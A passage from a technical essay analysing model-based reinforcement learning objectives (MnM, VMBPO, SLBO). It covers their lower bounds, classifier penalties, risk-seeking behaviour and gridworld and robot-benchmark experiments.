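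Lázaro-Gredilla, Ku and colleagues (2024), in *What type of inference is planning?*, make the preference for risk adjustable. Their planning objective, maximized over policies, is (1/λ) log E_p[exp(λR)], which is VMBPO's target with λ in place of η. It approaches the expected return as λ approaches zero. They conclude that the earlier kinds of inference suit planning only when the environment has little randomness. Nuijten, van de Laar and de Vries (2026), in *Expected Free Energy-based Planning as Variational Inference*, credit them with a correction that turns inference into maximizing expected reward. Under the 2024 formula, this is true only in the limit as λ approaches zero, because the objective still favors risk at any positive λ.

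### When a classifier supplies the penalty

To estimate the log-ratio, Eysenbach and colleagues take a recorded state and action, pair them with either the real next state or one drawn from the model, and train a classifier to output the probability C that the transition is real. With equal numbers of each, the best possible output is C = p/(p + q). It follows that

log C − log(1 − C) = log p − log q

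so the classifier's output gives the penalty without an explicit model of p. This works exactly only if the classifier is Bayes-optimal, meaning that it outputs the correct probability for every transition. Otherwise the bound can fail, and Eysenbach and colleagues name the classifier term as the main limitation of their work.

Suppose the model predicts a transition that is impossible in the real environment. The correct classifier output is C = 0, which gives an infinite penalty. If the classifier outputs 0.01 instead, the penalty is log 99, or about 4.6. Predicting the impossible transition then increases the model's objective whenever it raises the value of the next state by more than 4.6.

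A gain of 4.6 is large under the theorem's weighting of reward, because values are logarithms of guaranteed returns. The invented state must have a predicted return at least 99 times that of the state it replaces. At the junction, where the left turn always gives a return of 6, an invented reward of 10 would not outweigh the penalty, but one of 1,000 would. The score would then correspond to a return of 1,000/99, or about 10.1, and the supposed guarantee would exceed the real return of 6. Such a reward need not exist in the environment, because the algorithm also predicts rewards with a neural network, which can be wrong about states that no real run has reached.

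The published formula for the estimated reward makes this kind of exploitation much easier because it omits the factor 1−γ that the theorem puts in front of log r. The formula adds the classifier's log-ratio to the full log reward, so at γ = 0.99 reward counts 100 times as much relative to realism as in the theorem. Raising the reward at every later step by 4.7% then offsets a penalty of 4.6 for an invented transition. Without the factor, the inequality can fail even when the classifier is perfect.

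Training does little to lower a classifier output of 0.01 on a model transition, even when it should be much lower, because the loss, −log(1 − C), is only 0.01. Lowering the output to 0.0001 reduces the loss by less than 0.01 but doubles the penalty from 4.6 to 9.2. A classifier can therefore have a nearly perfect training loss and still give penalties that are far too small.

If the classifier overestimates the log-ratio by e on some transition, the score for that transition is too high by e. The total score can therefore exceed the logarithm of the real return by up to the discounted sum of these errors, averaged over the model's trajectories. At γ = 0.99, an average error of 0.01 per step adds up to 1. The return implied by the score could then be 2.7 times the real return, even if reward is weighted correctly.

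Training makes the errors less likely to cancel out. The model's objective includes the classifier's estimate of the log-ratio, so gradient steps move the model toward transitions that the classifier wrongly accepts. A classifier that is right on average over past transitions can still be biased toward accepting the transitions the model learns to produce, which is another instance of the optimizer's curse. Fu, Singh and colleagues (2018) similarly warn in *Variational Inverse Control with Events* that an agent can learn to exploit a classifier that serves as its reward, just as it can exploit a badly designed reward.

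The main defense is to keep retraining the classifier. Eysenbach and colleagues alternate between updating the classifier and updating the model, as in a generative adversarial network, where one network learns to produce realistic examples while another learns to tell them from real ones. Once the model often produces an impossible transition, the classifier receives many examples of it labeled as false, and its output for that transition should fall. This probably limits how long any one error lasts, but it doesn't restore the guarantee, because the model can keep making new errors and the bound can fail at any point during training.

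In VMBPO, Chow and colleagues instead estimate the ratio by training a network ν to maximize its average over the model's transitions minus the average of exp(ν) over real ones. The optimal ν is log q − log p, the size of the penalty. For an impossible transition, the second term never applies, so training keeps pushing ν upward at full strength. The push on the classifier is proportional to its output C, so at C = 0.01 it has faded to 1% of full strength. However, a real outcome missing from the data also looks impossible, so ν can penalize it too heavily.

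VMBPO's model also has less opportunity to exploit errors in ν. It learns from recorded transitions weighted by value, so its loss does not contain ν, and errors in ν affect it only indirectly, through the estimated values. However, the objective is risk-seeking even when ν is exact.

### Bounds that hold only near the data

Luo, Xu and colleagues (2018), in *Algorithmic Framework for Model-based Deep Reinforcement Learning with Theoretical Guarantees*, avoid both the logarithm and the log-ratio. They subtract a penalty D, which they call a discrepancy bound, directly from the ordinary model return. Let J(π, q) be the return of policy π under dynamics q, so that J(π, p) is its real return. Their lower bound is

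J(π, p) ≥ J(π, q) − D(q, π)

They require D to have the following properties:

- The inequality holds for every model and for every policy within a distance δ of a reference policy, which collected the data.
- D is zero when the model equals the real dynamics.
- The agent can estimate D from real runs of the reference policy, without new runs for each policy it considers.

At each round, the agent collects data with its current policy, which becomes the reference. It then searches for the model and policy that maximize J(π, q) − D(q, π), keeping the policy within δ of the reference. Luo and colleagues note that this joint search is equivalent to a reinforcement learning problem in which the agent's actions include choosing the dynamics. Levine identified the same control over the dynamics, but here the penalty D must be at least as large as the overstatement.

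The proof that the policy never gets worse is short. Let π be the current policy, and let π′ and q′ be the new policy and model. Then

J(π′, p) ≥ J(π′, q′) − D(q′, π′) ≥ J(π, p) − D(p, π) = J(π, p)

The first step is the lower bound. The second holds because the agent could have kept its current policy and chosen the real dynamics as its model, so its actual choice must score at least as high. The last step holds because D is zero for the real dynamics. Luo and colleagues also prove that repeated rounds converge to a policy that no small change can improve.

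These requirements protect against overstatement better than the logarithmic bound does. Rearranging the lower bound shows that the model return can exceed the real return by at most D. The requirements also ensure that, for a fixed policy, no model can score above the real return. The accurate model reaches that score, so an optimistic model can at best match it.

Luo and colleagues nevertheless describe their method as optimistic, because it chooses the most optimistic of the models that estimate the policy's value accurately. They expect this to encourage exploration in places the current penalty does not cover. A penalty that met every requirement exactly would leave no such places, so the optimism comes from the gap between that ideal penalty and one an agent can compute.

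The theorem assumes that the real dynamics belong to the class of models the agent can learn. If they don't, the agent could not have chosen them, so the second step of the proof fails, but the lower bound still holds. If D limits the model's error in both directions, as Luo and colleagues' versions do, a weaker result also holds: each round can lower the real return by at most twice the D of the best available model, measured for the current policy. But a loss of that size can recur in every round, so the policy may get steadily worse. Luo and colleagues suggest that the assumption may be less restrictive than it looks, because a model mainly needs to be accurate along the trajectories of the best policy. They leave open whether the assumption can be removed.

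Randomness in the environment causes a different problem. Eysenbach and colleagues object that the discrepancy measure is not zero in stochastic environments, even at the optimum. Luo and colleagues derive their simplest penalty, which is proportional to the distance between predicted and actual next states, for deterministic environments. Suppose an agent applies it to action A, which pays 1 or 10 with equal probability, using a model that predicts a single payment and a penalty equal to the average absolute error. Any prediction between 1 and 10 has an average error of 4.5, so the penalty is the same for the correct average of 5.5 as for the best outcome of 10. Maximizing the joint objective therefore leads the model to predict 10. The score is 10 − 4.5 = 5.5, which equals the real return, but the model return overstates it by 4.5. A squared error would reduce this overstatement because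 it is smallest at the true average.

The limit on the policy's movement comes from a problem with data. Luo and colleagues prove an exact formula for the model's error:

J(π, q) − J(π, p) = κ·E[G], where κ = γ/(1−γ)

Here G is the difference between the average value of the model's predicted next state and that of the real one, with both values computed in the model. The average is over the states and actions that the new policy π encounters in the real environment. The agent has no data from that policy yet, so it has to use states from the reference policy instead. Correcting for the change gives the penalty

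D = κ·ε₁ + κ²·δ·ε_max

where ε₁ is the average size of G on the reference policy's states, ε_max is its largest size on any state, and δ limits how far the policy has moved.

The second term grows quickly with the horizon. At γ = 0.99, κ² is about 9,800. If ε_max is 1 and δ is 0.01, the term is 98. The maximum return is 100 when rewards lie between 0 and 1, so the bound guarantees almost nothing. Reducing the term to 1 would require a δ of about 0.0001, so the policy could change only slightly in each round. At γ = 0.9, the bound is much more useful, because the original δ gives a term of 0.81 out of a maximum return of 10.

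The agent also can't measure ε_max from samples, because the largest error may be in a state it has never visited. This penalty therefore meets the first two requirements but not the third. Luo and colleagues acknowledge the difficulty and derive a refined version that depends less on the worst-case error but still includes it. Their practical algorithm drops the limit on how far the policy can move and does not train the model on return, so the theorem does not cover it.

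The exact log-ratio bound puts no such limit on the policy, but estimating the log-ratio loses much of that advantage. The classifier learns from real next states only at recorded states and actions, while the policy trains on model-generated states. As the policy moves away from the data, the classifier must evaluate transitions for which it has no real examples, and the theorem does not bound its errors there.

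## Exact tests in small gridworlds

In a small gridworld, where an agent moves between squares, a program can store every real transition probability in a table. It can then calculate the log-ratio exactly, without a trained classifier, and compare the objective with the policy's real return. Eysenbach and colleagues used such environments to test their algorithm, MnM, and compare it with VMBPO. Chow and colleagues tested VMBPO only on simulated control tasks, so the exact results for both algorithms come from MnM's developers.

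### Noise that points toward the goal

The first grid has 10 by 10 squares, some of them obstacles. The agent starts in the top-left corner and can move in four directions, but half the time the environment replaces its choice with a random move. Each step gives a reward of 0.001, except at the goal, where the reward is 10. Episodes last 200 steps, and γ is 0.9.

Eysenbach and colleagues compared MnM with VMBPO and with Q-learning, a standard algorithm that keeps a table of the estimated long-run value of each action in each state. The Q-learning agent had a perfect model of the grid. All three methods received the same amount of data and made the same number of updates, and their final scores came from the real environment. MnM solved the task faster than both of the others, even though its model was deliberately wrong.

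Eysenbach and colleagues suggest that the model's optimism explains this. Random moves go in all four directions equally often in the real grid, but tend to go toward the goal in MnM's model. Suppose the goal lies to the east, and the best model triples the weight of an eastward step relative to the others. If the agent chooses east, the model raises its chance of moving east from 62.5% to 83%. If it chooses north, the model raises its chance of drifting east from 12.5% to 30%. The agent therefore reaches the goal more often in the model than in reality, and the reward there affects its value estimates sooner.

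The experiment tests this optimism under ideal conditions. Eysenbach and colleagues calculated the model for this task by reweighting the true dynamics with the learned values, rather than training it on data, so it could exaggerate the probability of a possible move but could not make an impossible move possible. Their picture of the tilted noise also seems to come from an easier version of the grid. The appendix lists separate settings for it, in which 90% of moves are random, γ is 0.5, and the agent gets more reward for each step that brings it closer to the goal. With these rewards, the values rise toward the goal almost from the start, whereas on the sparse-reward grid they cannot do so until the agent has found the goal.

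The logarithm may also explain some of the speed. Under the theorem's formula, a step with a reward of 0.001 contributes −0.46 to the score, and a step at the goal contributes +0.46. If the value table starts at zero, as is common, every action the agent tries away from the goal soon looks worse than the actions it has not tried. This pushes the agent to explore systematically, even with an accurate model. Ordinary Q-learning lacks this push, because a reward of 0.001 makes a tried action look slightly better than an untried one.

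Two other results fit this explanation. VMBPO's model also favors high-value states, but VMBPO doesn't take the logarithm of the reward, and it learned more slowly than MnM. When Eysenbach and colleagues removed only the logarithm from MnM's reward on the same grid, performance fell sharply. They attribute VMBPO's poor result to its risk-seeking objective. That may be part of the reason, but every action on this grid is equally noisy, so a preference for risk can do little to change the agent's choices. The experiments lack a comparison with an agent that combines the logarithm of the reward with the accurate model.

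### Reusing the model for other goals

A transfer experiment separates the effect of the model from that of the logarithm more cleanly. Eysenbach and colleagues took the optimistic model that MnM had learned for one goal and moved the goal to three new places (A, B and C). For each new goal, they ran Q-learning once with the optimistic model and once with the true dynamics. To reach B or C, the agent had to go around the same wall as for the original goal. Goal A was less similar to the original but much easier to reach.

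The choice of model made little difference for A and B. For C, the agent learned the task only with the optimistic model, although with enough exploration Q-learning would eventually solve C with the true dynamics too. The learning algorithm was the same in both runs, so this is better evidence that the model itself can speed up learning. The results cover five random seeds and about 1,500 environment steps, fewer than eight episodes if each lasts 200 steps.

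The optimistic model probably helped with C because it carried over information about the first task. Its random moves already tended to lead around the wall, and the new goal required the same route. If the new goal were in the opposite direction, this bias would be a handicap, and the model could be pessimistic about reaching it. Suppose the model triples the weight of eastward steps, as before, but the new goal lies to the west. An agent that chooses west really moves west 62.5% of the time and east 12.5%. In the model, those figures are 50% and 30%, so average westward progress falls from 0.5 squares per step to 0.2.

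Eysenbach and colleagues conclude that the bias does not seem to hurt learning on dissimilar tasks. Their only evidence for this is goal A, which was easy enough to learn with either model. A hard goal on the far side of the starting square would be a stronger test.

### A choice with wind

Eysenbach and colleagues tested for risk-seeking on an even smaller problem, with three states. The agent can go left or right. The state on the right gives a slightly higher reward, but at each step there is a 50% chance that wind blows the agent out of it, so going left earns more on average. MnM learned to go left, while VMBPO, with temperature η = 1, learned to go right and received a lower and much more variable return.

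This confirms the prediction that maximizing the exponential of the return can lead to a worse decision even when the algorithm knows the dynamics exactly. It is weaker evidence that MnM handles risk correctly, because the safer action was also the better one and an overly cautious agent would also have passed the test.

The earlier delayed-reward example showed that MnM's simpler bound can be too cautious when some rewards are close to zero. The same can happen when rewards are random. Suppose the left state gives a reward of 1 at every step, while the right state gives 4 at first and then either 4 or 0.01 with equal chance at each later step. At γ = 0.9, the real return is 10 for going left and about 22 for going right. Even with the best model, the bound is only about 3.9 for going right, compared with 10 for going left. An agent that maximized the bound would go left and lose more than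 half of the available return.

### Plotting the objective against the real return

To check the lower bound directly, Eysenbach and colleagues reused the first grid's dynamics and replaced Q-learning with value iteration, which repeatedly recalculates every state's value from the values of the states that can follow it. This removed sampling error. The MnM objective stayed below the logarithm of the real return throughout, while the VMBPO objective overestimated the return.

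The theorem already proves the first result for an exact log-ratio, so the plot mainly checks that the program matches the algebra. A third curve, more relevant to overstatement, shows that the score also overestimated the real return when Eysenbach and colleagues removed the reward augmentation, taking out both the logarithm and the penalty. This score is the model return of an optimistic model, measured without error from neural networks or limited data. It confirms that a model trained on a valid lower bound can still overstate the policy's return.

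The rewards in this experiment also made the bound look tighter than it would have been on the original task. Each ordinary step paid 1 instead of 0.001, while the goal still paid 10. The difference is easy to see for an agent that walks to a goal 18 steps away, without any random moves, and stays there:

| Reward per ordinary step | Real return | Return the bound guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 15.0 | 0.04 |
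| 1 | 23.5 | 14.1 |

With the original rewards, the bound would be valid but would say almost nothing about how well this agent does.

Eysenbach and colleagues also plotted the tighter bound, which uses learned stopping probabilities. They did not expect it to reach the real return, because their model had no memory.

According to the appendix, value iteration diverged unless each update averaged the old and new versions of the policy and model, with a mixing weight of 0.5. This is surprising because, for the theorem's objective, choosing the best model and action at every state brings any two sets of values closer together by at least a factor of γ on each pass, so value iteration should converge without averaging. Chow and colleagues prove a similar result for VMBPO's updates. The divergence therefore suggests that MnM's updates differed from the exact ones, possibly because the published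 model loss leaves out the factor γ in front of the next state's value. Sharing an objective between the model and the policy did not make their joint training stable.

### Obstacles that the model cannot see

Eysenbach and colleagues also built a 15 by 15 grid in which, unlike in the experiments so far, the model could not represent the real dynamics. Moves are deterministic, the reward is 100 at the goal and 1 in every other square, and γ is again 0.9. The model has to make the same prediction for all nine squares in each 3 by 3 block, but the obstacles are smaller than a block. Eysenbach and colleagues created these predictions by averaging the dynamics within each block.

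Suppose a block of nine squares has a wall immediately to the east of three of them, and the way east is clear from the other six. The model then predicts that a move east succeeds two times in three from every square in the block, including the three where the wall makes it impossible. Without the penalty, the agent headed for the wall and never reached the goal, but with the penalty it went around the wall and solved the task.

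The penalty also discourages some safe moves. A move east from any of the six clear squares always succeeds, but the model predicts that the agent will stay in place one time in three. That outcome is also impossible, so the exact penalty is again infinite. The objective therefore rules out moving east from anywhere in the block, and the agent has to keep away from the obstacle or approach it from a different direction. This is a clear case of drift toward predictable dynamics, and here it helped because it kept the agent from trying to walk through the wall. However, the agent may have to take a detour, and each extra step reduces the discounted value of the goal's reward by 10%. If every route to the goal required one of these moves, they would all score minus infinity, and the objective could not be used to rank them.

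Eysenbach and colleagues calculated the classifier's output exactly from the true and coarse dynamics, but value iteration also could not handle the resulting infinite penalties. They therefore used label smoothing, which moves the classifier's target labels away from 0 and 1, with a parameter of 0.7. Under the usual formula, this keeps the classifier's output between 0.35 and 0.65, so the largest possible penalty is only about 0.62. That was evidently enough to redirect the agent in this grid. However, the penalty no longer gives a lower bound, because the gain from an impossible move would outweigh its penalty if the move raised the guaranteed return by more than 86%.

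This experiment tests how the penalty corrects the policy. It doesn't test what joint training would do to a coarse model, because the model's errors came from averaging squares together, not from training that favored reward. The objective counts only predictions for states and actions that the policy encounters in the model, so joint training could make the shared prediction correct along the policy's chosen route and wrong beside the obstacles. This could reduce the need for detours, but it would make the model less useful for a policy that took another route.

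### Why removing the penalty gave opposite results

On the coarse grid, removing the penalty sent the agent into a wall. On the first grid, with its random moves, Eysenbach and colleagues found that removing the penalty had little effect and may even have improved performance slightly. They warn against reading too much into the result on the first grid, because they had already found on the coarse grid that the penalty matters when the model is inaccurate.

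The two results are consistent because the models made different kinds of errors. The coarse model predicted moves that could not happen, and the penalty was the only part of the objective that could rule them out. On the first grid, the model could only change the probabilities of moves that could happen. Even if it raised the probability of an accidental move from the real 12.5% to 100%, the penalty would be 2.08.

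Removing a finite penalty can also leave the agent's choice unchanged. In the earlier example, where the model triples the weight of an eastward step, suppose the other three neighboring squares score zero. With the penalty, going east is worth 0.81 and going any other direction is worth 0.22. Without it, those values rise to 0.92 and 0.33. Both overstate the return, but they still differ by 0.59, so the agent still goes east.

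This only works while the model's bias is mild. If the model multiplied the weight of an eastward step by 1,000, the gap between choosing east and choosing another direction would be 1.60 with the penalty but only 0.04 without it. In such a model, the agent would move east almost regardless of its choice, so without the penalty it would have little reason to choose well. The bias on the first grid was probably much weaker. For an agent that could walk straight to the goal, the best model would favor a forward step over a backward one by a factor of about 5 next to the goal, and by less farther away.

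It also helps that every action on the first grid is equally noisy, because optimism then raises each action's value by a similar amount. When actions differ in risk, the penalty can matter even if the model can represent the real dynamics exactly. In the earlier choice between a certain 6 and a gamble on 10 or 1, removing the penalty made the agent choose the gamble, even though the model contained only outcomes that could really happen.

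## What the deep-learning versions change, and what then ties the model to the data

In a gridworld, a program can calculate the log-ratio and the values exactly. An algorithm for simulated robots has to estimate both with neural networks, and its developers often change the objective to make training work. Luo and colleagues trained the model without using the return. Eysenbach and colleagues removed the penalty from the policy's reward but kept rewarding the model for predicting valuable states. Chow and colleagues kept their full objective, which was never a lower bound on expected return. None of these algorithms maximizes a proven lower bound on real return, so something else has to keep their models realistic.

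### SLBO trains its model on data alone

Luo and colleagues' practical algorithm, Stochastic Lower Bound Optimization (SLBO), drops their theorem's limit on how far the policy can move. It also applies a stop-gradient to the model return, which means that the update treats the model as fixed there and no training signal passes through it. The objective becomes

maximize J(π, sg(q)) − λ·L(q)

where sg marks the stop-gradient, L(q) is the model's prediction error on recorded runs, and λ is a weight. The model appears in both terms but learns only from the second.

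Under the theorem's joint objective, a small λ would allow a less accurate model in exchange for higher return. In SLBO, changing λ only rescales the model's loss, and its optimizer, Adam, largely cancels that rescaling.

To calculate the loss, the model starts from a recorded state and predicts H steps ahead. It uses the recorded actions and feeds its own predictions back in. The loss is the average over recorded runs of

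(1/H) Σᵢ ‖Δŝᵢ − Δsᵢ‖

where Δsᵢ is the real change in state at step i and Δŝᵢ is the predicted change. Under the joint objective, this kind of error let the model predict a payment of 10 when the real average was 5.5. With the stop-gradient, nothing favors 10 over 5.5.

The policy can still exploit the model's accidental errors, and has many chances to do so. Each of SLBO's 100 rounds begins with 10,000 real steps, followed by 20 cycles of 100 model updates and 40 policy updates. Each policy update uses a batch of 4,000 simulated steps, which makes about 3.2 million simulated steps for every 10,000 real ones. Trust-region policy optimization (TRPO), which updates the policy, limits the size of each update, but 800 updates per round can still move the policy far from the data.

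Alternating between training the model and training the policy seems to help. Luo and colleagues compared SLBO, which alternates, with a more standard algorithm that finishes training the model in each round before it starts on the policy. When they tuned the standard algorithm on Ant, a simulated four-legged robot, 200 policy updates per round worked better than 400 or 800. SLBO did best with 800, the most they tried. This is probably because a policy trained long enough on a fixed model learns to exploit the model's errors, and errors that keep changing are harder to exploit. Luo and colleagues compare the changing model to an ensemble, a group of models trained on the same task. They also noticed that SLBO's policy overfitted to the model in the first few rounds, so alternating did not remove the problem.

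SLBO was tested on five simulated robots (Swimmer, Half Cheetah, Humanoid, Ant and Walker), with episodes of up to 500 steps and ten random seeds. Within a million real steps, it learned faster and reached higher scores than the standard model-based algorithm and two methods that learn without a model, TRPO and soft actor-critic (SAC). It also matched or beat the scores that TRPO reached after eight million steps. SAC overtook it on Ant after two million steps.

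SLBO's advantage is less clear in the benchmark scores that Ghugare and colleagues list for 200,000 real steps. It scores lower than SAC on three of five tasks, including HalfCheetah, where it scores 1,097 to SAC's 3,460.

Most of the ablations concern the data term. Squaring the prediction error made results significantly worse on four of the five robots. This supports the part of the theory that SLBO still uses, because Luo and colleagues' simplest bound uses the unsquared distance. Predicting two or four steps ahead could improve on predicting one, but predicting eight could make results worse. Rewarding the policy for randomness also helped, but less so late in training, so Luo and colleagues turned the reward off halfway through.

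Luo and colleagues give the finding most relevant to joint objectives only a few lines in their conclusion. They observed that training the model to raise the return could make optimization unstable and did not generally improve performance. They publish no results for that version, so the size of the effect is unknown, and they leave open whether a better implementation could make the optimism useful. SLBO's good results are therefore evidence for its data term and alternating updates, not for training a model on return.

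### MnM-approx takes the penalty away from the policy

Eysenbach and colleagues made nearly the opposite change. For robot tasks they use a version of MnM called MnM-approx, in which the value term still trains the model but the policy trains on the plain reward instead of the augmented one. The policy is therefore trained to maximize the model return, with no correction for anything the model makes too likely. This change also allows rewards to be zero or negative.

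They made this change because the penalty hurt performance. They show one example, from a preliminary version of MnM, in which a robot arm has to open a drawer. They made the task harder by removing the part of the reward that guides the arm toward the handle, so the agent has to discover the drawer by exploring. The penalty discourages exploration because it lowers the score of transitions that the model predicts badly, which are often unfamiliar ones. Many exploration methods instead give the agent a bonus for model error.

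This looks like harmful drift toward predictable dynamics, but the plot shows only that performance fell, not where the agent went. A badly trained classifier could also have lowered performance by giving misleading penalties. In the gridworld with obstacles too small for the model to represent, the same penalty allowed the agent to reach the goal. The results may differ because the gridworld agent planned with complete information and had nothing to explore.

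### Why the best model becomes more optimistic

The change to the policy's reward also changes the best model, even though the formula for the model's objective stays the same. Eysenbach and colleagues do not draw this conclusion, but it follows from their formulas. Given a perfect classifier, the best model, q*, still multiplies the real probability of each next state by a weight of exp(V(s′)), but the meaning of V changes.

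In the theorem, V is the logarithm of a guaranteed return, so the weight is proportional to that return. In MnM-approx, V comes from a network trained on the plain reward, so it estimates the return, and the weight is the exponential of that estimate. Chow and colleagues explicitly derive a best model of this form for VMBPO.

For the earlier action A, which gives a reward of 10 or 1 with equal probability, the best model for MnM-approx assigns the 10 a probability of 99.99%, as VMBPO's does at temperature 1. VMBPO's penalty lowers A's score to 9.31, and the theorem's whole-run bound brings it back to the real average of 5.5. The policy's objective in MnM-approx has no penalty, so A scores about 10. In principle, MnM-approx therefore overstates returns more than either of the objectives it resembles.

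Large rewards make this more extreme. A simulated cheetah that earns 10 per step has a value of about 1,000 at γ = 0.99. If one possible next state is worth 1% more than another, the difference in value is 10, and the best model multiplies the odds of the better state by about 22,000.

On most robot benchmarks, however, each action has only one possible outcome. The exact log-ratio then rules out every other prediction, so q* is the same as the real dynamics, as Eysenbach and colleagues point out. In these deterministic tasks, the value term can distort the model only through errors in the classifier or the limits of the networks.

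Two of the techniques for stabilizing the classifier make such errors certain. One is label smoothing, which sets the classifier's target for model transitions to 0.1 instead of 0. Even a perfect classifier then gives an impossible transition a probability of 0.1 of being real, so the penalty is only log 9, or 2.2. A correct prediction gets a small bonus of 0.2. An impossible prediction therefore scores higher than a correct one if it raises the next state's value by more than 2.4, which is 0.24% of the cheetah's value of 1,000. A model that fully maximized this objective would predict a jump straight to the most valuable state it could output.

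The other technique adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to the classifier's inputs during training, which hides small errors. If the inputs are rescaled to a standard deviation of 1 before the noise is added, the pull of the value term balances that of the classifier when the prediction is off by roughly 0.1² times the slope of the value function. For example, if the value rises by 10 for each standard deviation of some state variable, the model's prediction for that variable is too favorable by about 0.1 standard deviations, and the predicted next state is worth about 1 more than the real one.

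These calculations describe the optimum of the training objective, and real training may stop well short of it. When a network already predicts accurately, the objective strongly pulls small deviations back toward the data and gives no direct signal that predicting a distant, impossible state would score better.

### A sliding puck and a steadier cheetah

Eysenbach and colleagues found the expected distortions in two learned models. In Pusher, where a robot arm has to move a puck, the model predicted that the puck would start moving toward the gripper before the gripper touched it. In HalfCheetah, the model raised the probability that the cheetah would stay upright after tripping.

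Both tasks are deterministic, so the model cannot be exaggerating lucky outcomes that sometimes occur in the real environment. Eysenbach and colleagues attribute the distortions to the networks' limited capacity, which makes deterministic dynamics look random. They suggest that both errors may help learning, as optimism may have done in the gridworld. But the puck error could also hurt learning, because a policy that learns to wait for the puck would earn nothing in the real environment.

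The two examples show that the model can err toward higher reward, but not how often this happens or how much it changes the return. A model trained only for accuracy can also predict physically impossible movements, and the inspection did not include one for comparison.

### Signs that the overstatement stayed small

Measurements on other tasks suggest that the bias was mild. On the drawer task, Eysenbach and colleagues tracked the value estimates of MnM-approx and MBPO, the maximum-likelihood baseline. MBPO's estimates rose very high early in training and then fell, which suggests that its policy was exploiting the model. The estimates from MnM-approx were more accurate and more stable, and they were also more stable on a second task.

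The policy in MnM-approx trains on plain reward, so these values estimate an ordinary return. This is the closest the experiments come to measuring overstatement. The result is the opposite of what we would expect from the formula for q* alone. It shows that accidental errors in a model trained on data can inflate values more than a deliberate bias toward value does. But Eysenbach and colleagues chose the drawer task because the two methods performed differently there, so it may not be typical.

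The model's prediction error on held-out data also stayed fairly low in most runs. On one task with a robotic claw, all three seeds approached the error of a maximum-likelihood model without quite reaching it. On the drawer task, three of five seeds ended with a much lower error than the maximum-likelihood model, while the other two seem not to have converged. A model with a low average error can still get a few transitions badly wrong, as Lambert and colleagues' attack on the cart-and-pole model showed.

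MnM-approx performed about as well as MBPO on HalfCheetah, Hopper and Walker2d. It beat MBPO on all four claw tasks, which involve complicated contact between the claw and an object, and SAC on two of them. On one claw task, it also beat two other remedies for objective mismatch, one that trains the model to be accurate about value and one that gives more weight to valuable states when fitting the data.

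None of these results isolates the effect of the value term. Eysenbach and colleagues say that MnM-approx differs from MBPO only in its model update, but that update both replaces maximum likelihood with a classifier and adds the value of the predicted next state. They explain the claw results by saying that a model trained against a classifier is probably more accurate, an explanation that doesn't involve optimism. A version with the classifier and no value term would separate the two effects, but they report no such test on the robot tasks.

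### How far a comparison with MBPO can be trusted

MBPO is also a less reliable baseline than it seemed when MnM appeared. *Stealing That Free Lunch* (Barkley and Fridovich-Keil, 2024) compared MBPO with SAC, the algorithm that MBPO extends with simulated data. MBPO did consistently better on six tasks from OpenAI Gym, the suite that includes HalfCheetah. But on at least six of fifteen tasks from the similar DeepMind Control Suite, MBPO never improved on its random starting policy, while SAC learned normally.

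Their version of MBPO used one-step simulated transitions from recorded states, as MnM-approx does, but its value estimates were usually far too low, and they were too high on tasks with a four-legged robot. Short rollouts alone therefore do not make a model reliable, and a model trained only on data can be badly wrong without overstating returns.

Barkley and Fridovich-Keil also replaced the learned model with the real simulator. MBPO then improved on tasks where it had failed completely, but it still did not consistently beat SAC on four of the six tasks in this test. If a policy can trail a model-free method even with a perfect model, its real return is weak evidence of its model's accuracy. The good results of MnM-approx are therefore also weak evidence that its model is accurate.

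In *A Forensic Analysis of Synthetic Data in RL*, Barkley and Fridovich-Keil (2025) traced many of these failures to two details of MBPO's model. A single network predicted both the reward and the change in state, and because the two had very different scales, it learned the reward badly. On a task where a humanoid has to stand up, the predicted rewards fell to near zero, which lowered the value estimates. The network also predicted the change in state instead of the next state, which made its predictions more uncertain on this task. Correcting both details let MBPO beat SAC on five of seven tasks where it had previously failed.

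The scale problem may not affect the MBPO baseline in the MnM experiments, because Eysenbach and colleagues rescaled the changes in state before training. But both the baseline and MnM-approx still predicted changes. A maximum-likelihood model that predicted the next state directly might have closed some of the gap on the claw tasks, but nobody seems to have tested this.

### What still restrains the model in MnM-approx

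The classifier is the only part of the model's loss that compares predictions with recorded transitions. Without it, the model would learn to predict whichever next state has the highest value, much as the naive model at the junction predicted a reward of 10 for every turn. Eysenbach and colleagues report no experiment that removes it from the model's loss. They found that a large classifier network was important for stable learning, and that two common ways of smoothing such networks, gradient penalties and spectral normalization, worsened performance.

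Short rollouts are the only restraint that "Mismatched No More" tests by itself. MnM-approx simulates a single step from a state the agent has visited. On the drawer task, performance fell steadily as the rollouts got longer. We would expect this if errors build up over a rollout, but it would probably also happen with a model trained for accuracy, so it is not specific evidence of optimism.

One-step rollouts keep the model's inputs realistic, but overstatement still accumulates because the value function bases each state's value on that of the predicted next state, which depends on the prediction after that. Luo and colleagues' formula gives the total as γ/(1−γ) times the average one-step error in value. In the earlier calculation with the noisy classifier, the predicted next state was worth 1 too much. If that were the average error, the return would be too high by 99 at γ = 0.99, or about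 10% for a cheetah with a real return of 1,000. The model in this example is wrong by only a tenth of a standard deviation, which would be hard to see in an animation.

The choice of actions may also limit errors. Eysenbach and colleagues' version of MBPO repeats the action the agent really took in that state in half of its simulated steps, so the true outcome is in the model's training data. They report that this slightly improved MBPO. MnM-approx follows the same training protocol, so it probably does this too, but they do not test the effect there.

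The value term also starts late. The model and classifier first train for 100,000 batches on 10,000 transitions from a random policy. Policy training then begins, but Eysenbach and colleagues wait another 100,000 batches before adding the value term to the model's loss, because early value estimates are poor. The delay does not change which model is optimal, but the model is already close to the data when the value term starts pushing it toward higher value. Because the smoothed classifier penalizes impossible transitions so little, that starting point could matter a great deal.

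When the value term applies, it uses the lower of two value networks' estimates. If the networks' errors are independent and Gaussian, with zero mean and equal standard deviation, the lower estimate is on average 0.56 standard deviations too low. Using it makes training less likely to steer the model toward states that only one network overestimates. It doesn't remove the deliberate bias toward states that really are valuable.

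Fresh real data is probably the most important check on the policy. MnM-approx takes one real step for every 20 to 40 updates. If the policy waits for the puck to slide over, the puck stays where it is in the next real run, and the classifier can learn to classify the model's prediction that it would move as unrealistic. This corrects the model in the situations where its overly optimistic predictions lead the policy. An agent trained on a fixed dataset would get no such correction.

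Eysenbach and colleagues did not separately test the effects of the delay, the lower of two estimates or the supply of fresh data, so we can't tell from their experiments which of these kept the model close to reality, or whether it would have drifted without them. They also found that training the classifier for longer mattered, since its loss often stalled at around 10,000 batches and began to fall again only much later.

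### VMBPO fits real transitions and keeps the penalty

VMBPO changes less than the other two algorithms when implemented with neural networks. Its policy is still trained with the estimated log-ratio penalty, and its model is still fitted to recorded transitions with weights that depend on value.

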